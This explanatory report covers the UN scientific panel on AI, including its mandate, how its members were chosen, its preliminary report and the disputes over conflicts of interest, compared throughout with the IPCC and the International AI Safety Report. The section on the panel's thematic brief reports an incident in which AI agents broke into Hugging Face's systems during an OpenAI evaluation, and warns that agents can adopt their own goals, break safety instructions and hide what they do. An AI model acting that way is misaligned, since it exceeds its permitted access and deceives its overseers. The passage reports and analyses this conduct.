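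Bengio told Transformer that he foresaw no treaties but hoped the summit would help countries coordinate informally. The summit also divided its attention between the Report and the UN's panel, whose members the General Assembly had appointed that month. António Guterres said beforehand that he would explain the panel's purpose in his message to the heads of state in Delhi, according to a United Nations transcript. Michael Kratsios made clear there that the American delegation wanted no global governance of AI.

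At this stage, governments supported the Report only through nominations and forewords, neither of which committed them to using its findings. The Seoul summit is still where leaders came closest to making that promise.

The edition was also presented away from the summits, at Daystar University in Kenya. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered the presentation and highlighted the finding that in much of Africa fewer than one person in ten uses AI. Kenya has a seat on the advisory panel, but the new scope left out material on bias and poorly served languages that would also have been useful to a Kenyan audience.

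A year after Britain promised to look for a long-term home for the Secretariat, it was still in the UK AI Security Institute. The one visible change was that five of its fourteen staff came from Mila, up from two of ten. This made the Secretariat a little less British, but it also meant that more of the staff came from an institute the Chair had founded.

The press release for the 2026 edition did not name a new home for the report or give a date for a third edition. By then the UN had also chosen Bengio for its AI panel.

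### The terms of the UN panel

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which the panel presents its report.

The panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one report a year, which should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase close to the IPCC's own. They may add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and report to the General Assembly up to twice a year. Military uses of AI are outside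 their remit.

The resolution has no procedure for governments to approve or even comment on a draft of the panel's report. Some designers had wanted one. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* responded to an early draft of the resolution. It proposed a committee of experts to write the annual report and a separate advisory council that could review it and add footnotes, much as members of Bengio's panel could record dissent. The summary of the initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended that the experts on this committee have no direct ties to industry or government, though up to three people with industry ties could join each working group.

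Governments argued over how much influence they should have over the panel. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks. He writes that the developing countries wanted some role in guiding the panel and more say over who joined it, and that the richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies.

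The way the Report was produced helps explain the two sides' positions. Rich countries had been comfortable with a British-run process in which one scientist made the final decisions. Countries that had little part in designing that process had more reason to want a formal role, since the experts on such bodies tend to come from other countries.

Oweke explains that governments also could not agree on how the panel should work, so they adopted a vague resolution. The IPCC's plenary decides its rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write equivalent rules with little guidance from governments.

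### How the UN chose forty members

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ* on the panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General*, called this review independent, although all three are parts of the UN system that he leads or coordinates. He then recommended a single list of forty people, 19 women and 21 men. The resolution required a balance of regions and sexes and no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

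The UN announced the list on 4 February 2026, the day after the Report's second edition came out. It included Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) also highlighted Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind.

The General Assembly might have approved the list by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. According to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

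The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach" and said that the UN should not try to regulate AI. The panel has no power to regulate, and the Global Dialogue, which this objection fits better, only holds discussions. The Inquirer reported that she also said the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the UN had not chosen the panel's members transparently.

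Her last point has some merit. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but governments voted on a complete list, and nobody outside the UN could compare the forty people chosen with the 2,560 or more applicants it had rejected. The worry about authoritarian influence is less convincing, because the resolution gives governments no way to change a finding. American allies had helped to keep such a provision out.

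Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the nominee helped manage a leading state-owned Russian bank and had close links to other Russian institutions. Britain welcomed the panel but asked its members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish them. Britain had published such rules for Bengio's report in February 2024, three months before the first edition.

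### The preliminary report and Geneva

The UN panel's forty members met for the first time on 3 March, mostly online, and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They met in person in Madrid in April and published their first report, which they called "preliminary", on 1 July, four months after their first meeting. By comparison, Bengio had been given about six months for the 2024 interim report, which covered a narrower subject and had a full-time staff.

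Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in society, including health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, infrastructure and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance of AI

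The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also restated the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired both projects, and Mila records that several people from its community also worked on the UN report. An official who finds the same warning in both documents could mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first, even though some of the same people wrote both.

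The division of labour between the two reports has not held well either. Bengio had narrowed his Report to the risks at the frontier so that the UN panel could deal with the wider effects of AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel still put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, and covered the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems in much less depth. They note that this matched the research interests of some of the best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but think the panel should have explained how it ranked its subjects. If they are right, the wider harms that the Report left to the panel now get less attention than they did in 2025.

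Tucker and colleagues, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, also criticized the panel for smoothing over its disagreements, noting only that "no member endorses every point". Bengio's writers had usually set out the opposing camps. Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel relied on developers' figures for much of what it wrote about capabilities, despite warning that developers conduct many safety assessments of their own systems. The 2025 Report had at least marked sources from AI companies with an asterisk.

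Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that "learn from experience represented by data", leaves out the people and companies that build them. The panel had some reason not to tie its definition to one technique, since techniques change, but it could still have mentioned the makers.

Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups took part in the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, as UN News (2026) had described beforehand. Estonia and El Salvador provided the co-chairs. Under the resolution, the panel presents its report at each Dialogue, participants hold thematic discussions, and the co-chairs write their own summary. Delegates don't negotiate a text about the findings, so no government had to accept or reject them in Geneva. The co-chairs of the second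 Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The panel's next annual report is due there.

### A brief on one incident

Within three months, the panel used its power to write thematic briefs, publishing the first on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation at OpenAI.

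The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together: the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. According to the panel, the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

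The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about this was not evidence that such systems would stay controllable. This goes further than the January 2025 edition of the Report, which considered the necessary abilities unlikely for several years unless progress was extremely rapid. Progress since then has been fast, so the two texts do not strictly contradict each other.

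On the day the brief came out, some of the panel's members tried to calm the debate. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, an AFP story, reports that Barral thought "investing in fear" was unhelpful. Ressa said people talked as if the danger were either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree.

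The brief's main advantage was speed. It came out within weeks of the incident and before the leaders' speeches, when an IPCC working group would still have been scoping an outline. But the panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand records, so its members depend on what companies and outside investigators release. The brief also dealt with the kind of risk that Bengio had kept for his other report, and a Key Update could have covered the same ground.

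Guterres backed the brief and invited experts from the leading AI companies and the safety institutes to work with the panel. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration the same day stating that AI must remain under human direction. Guterres highlighted its call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would be much closer to the body the scientists at Venice had asked for than to any assessment body.

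### Five questions for the UN panel

The table compares the UN panel with the other two bodies on the five points that anyone designing such a panel has to settle.

| | IPCC | The Report, 2026 edition | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Member governments in plenary | British government, under the Bletchley mandate | UN General Assembly, by resolution |
| What it covers | Climate science, impacts and adaptation, mitigation | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI, and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
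| Who writes it, from what | Hundreds of volunteers, mainly from peer-reviewed papers | More than 30 writers under the Chair, from published research | 40 members appointed by the Assembly, from existing research; panel sets its own rules on evidence |
| Who has the last word | Government delegates, line by line for the summary | The Chair | The panel |
| How often, and from what home | Every five to seven years; its own secretariat, with money from UN agencies and governments | Yearly so far, with shorter updates; UK AI Security Institute, with staff from Mila | Yearly, with briefs when needed; UN digital technology office, with voluntary donations |

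On the first point, the UN panel is closer to the IPCC than the Report is, because every UN member took part in creating the panel. On the fourth, it is closer to the Report. Tucker and colleagues were unsure whether governments would filter the panel's work as they do the IPCC's summaries. Governments seem unlikely to do so openly, because the UN states that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and the resolution has no approval stage. They still have some indirect influence, because they voted on the members and can end the panel's mandate.

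The resolution doesn't explain how the panel should settle disagreements among its forty members, who come from many disciplines and meet mostly online. They could vote, let Bengio and his co-chair rule, or print the competing views. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to publish its method, along with fixed terms for confidence like the IPCC's. IPCC delegates can look up the equivalent rules and object if authors break them.

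The UN panel has a more secure home than the Report, but its funding and survival are not guaranteed. The General Assembly told the secretary-general to support the panel "within existing resources" and relied on voluntary donations for the rest. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry, have contributed. The Assembly may decide on the panel's future at a review in 2027, although the panel's members have been appointed until February 2029. The American government, which opposes the panel, could use the review to argue for closing it.

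### Who pays the members

The resolution requires every candidate to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. It does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, though the Assembly wanted donations to the panel made public "in the interest of full transparency". It also has no rule on what should happen after a member discloses a conflict, such as excluding that member from a chapter.

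Tucker and colleagues had raised the problem in July. The preliminary report named the panel's donors but not the amounts or conditions, and it contained no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Among the bodies they compared, the European Medicines Agency lets the public search its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. They thought the European Medicines Agency's approach suited the UN panel best. They also wanted a committee with the power to make members stand aside, and a secretariat separate from the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote.

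They also had interests to declare. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The dispute became public on 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to his headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the newspaper presented its findings. The UN's standing answer, in its *FAQ*, is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help ensure that the panel's advice is impartial.

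A grant from an investor in an AI company is a weaker tie to that company than a salary from it. By Oweke's count, four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Their employers were publicly known when governments voted, and readers can judge Barral's remark about fear knowing that she works for Google DeepMind. A member whose research depends on a company's investor may be less compromised than she is, but readers can't take into account a tie they haven't heard of.

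The brief was critical of OpenAI, blaming neglected security and questioning how developers train agents. This is slight evidence against the idea that the panel's ties led it to go easy on the companies. But donors can also influence which questions researchers study, and this would be harder to detect in a text than leniency. Tucker and colleagues had suspected a bias of this kind in the panel's priorities, though they attributed it to the members' own research agendas rather than to funding.

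Publishing the declarations would address much of this concern with few drawbacks. Under the UN's current approach, readers have to trust a process they can't inspect, and the members' expertise doesn't make up for that. A rule on when members must stand aside would be harder to write. Few people understand the most advanced systems without having worked for the companies or taken money connected with them, so a strict rule could leave the panel without enough of the knowledge it needs.

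### Other models

Rishi Bommasani argued in a 2025 paper that the NeurIPS conference, rather than a new panel, should build agreement among AI researchers. The Report synthesised the evidence, but nobody was responsible for finding out what researchers as a group accepted. He suggested that NeurIPS begin with small trials that drew on the IPCC's experience. He anticipated and rejected the objections that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus and that policy is outside the conference's remit.

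Bommasani's proposal would involve far more researchers than a panel of forty and would not need a vote in the General Assembly. But governments would have no part in it and might ignore the result, as several had ignored the agricultural assessment of 2008. Companies employ many of the people who attend NeurIPS, so conflicts of interest would return on a larger scale. A statement from the conference might work better as evidence for the UN panel than as a replacement for it, because the forty members would find it easier to state a point plainly if most specialists had formally agreed on it.

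The IPCC looked like a less attractive model by the end of 2026 than it had in 2023. Its governments were still arguing over a timetable, and Oweke noted that politics had made its approval sessions increasingly difficult. Tucker and colleagues considered line-by-line approval its most serious independence problem. The designers of the UN panel kept the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy but dropped the government plenary. Oweke still sees one advantage in the IPCC's slow cycle, because it leaves time for the extensive review that makes the final text robust.

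Bengio has continued to use the climate comparison. At a session on science in AI governance where Guterres also spoke, he drew parallels with climate science while explaining how difficult it is to reach a consensus on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. But the September brief was unusual for a climate-style body, because in it the panel examined one accident, identified its causes and considered what they meant for other systems. Panel member Qinghua Lu pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people learned to manage danger through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Air accident investigators can seize a flight recorder and interview the crew, but the UN panel would need new powers from governments to investigate the next incident in the same way.
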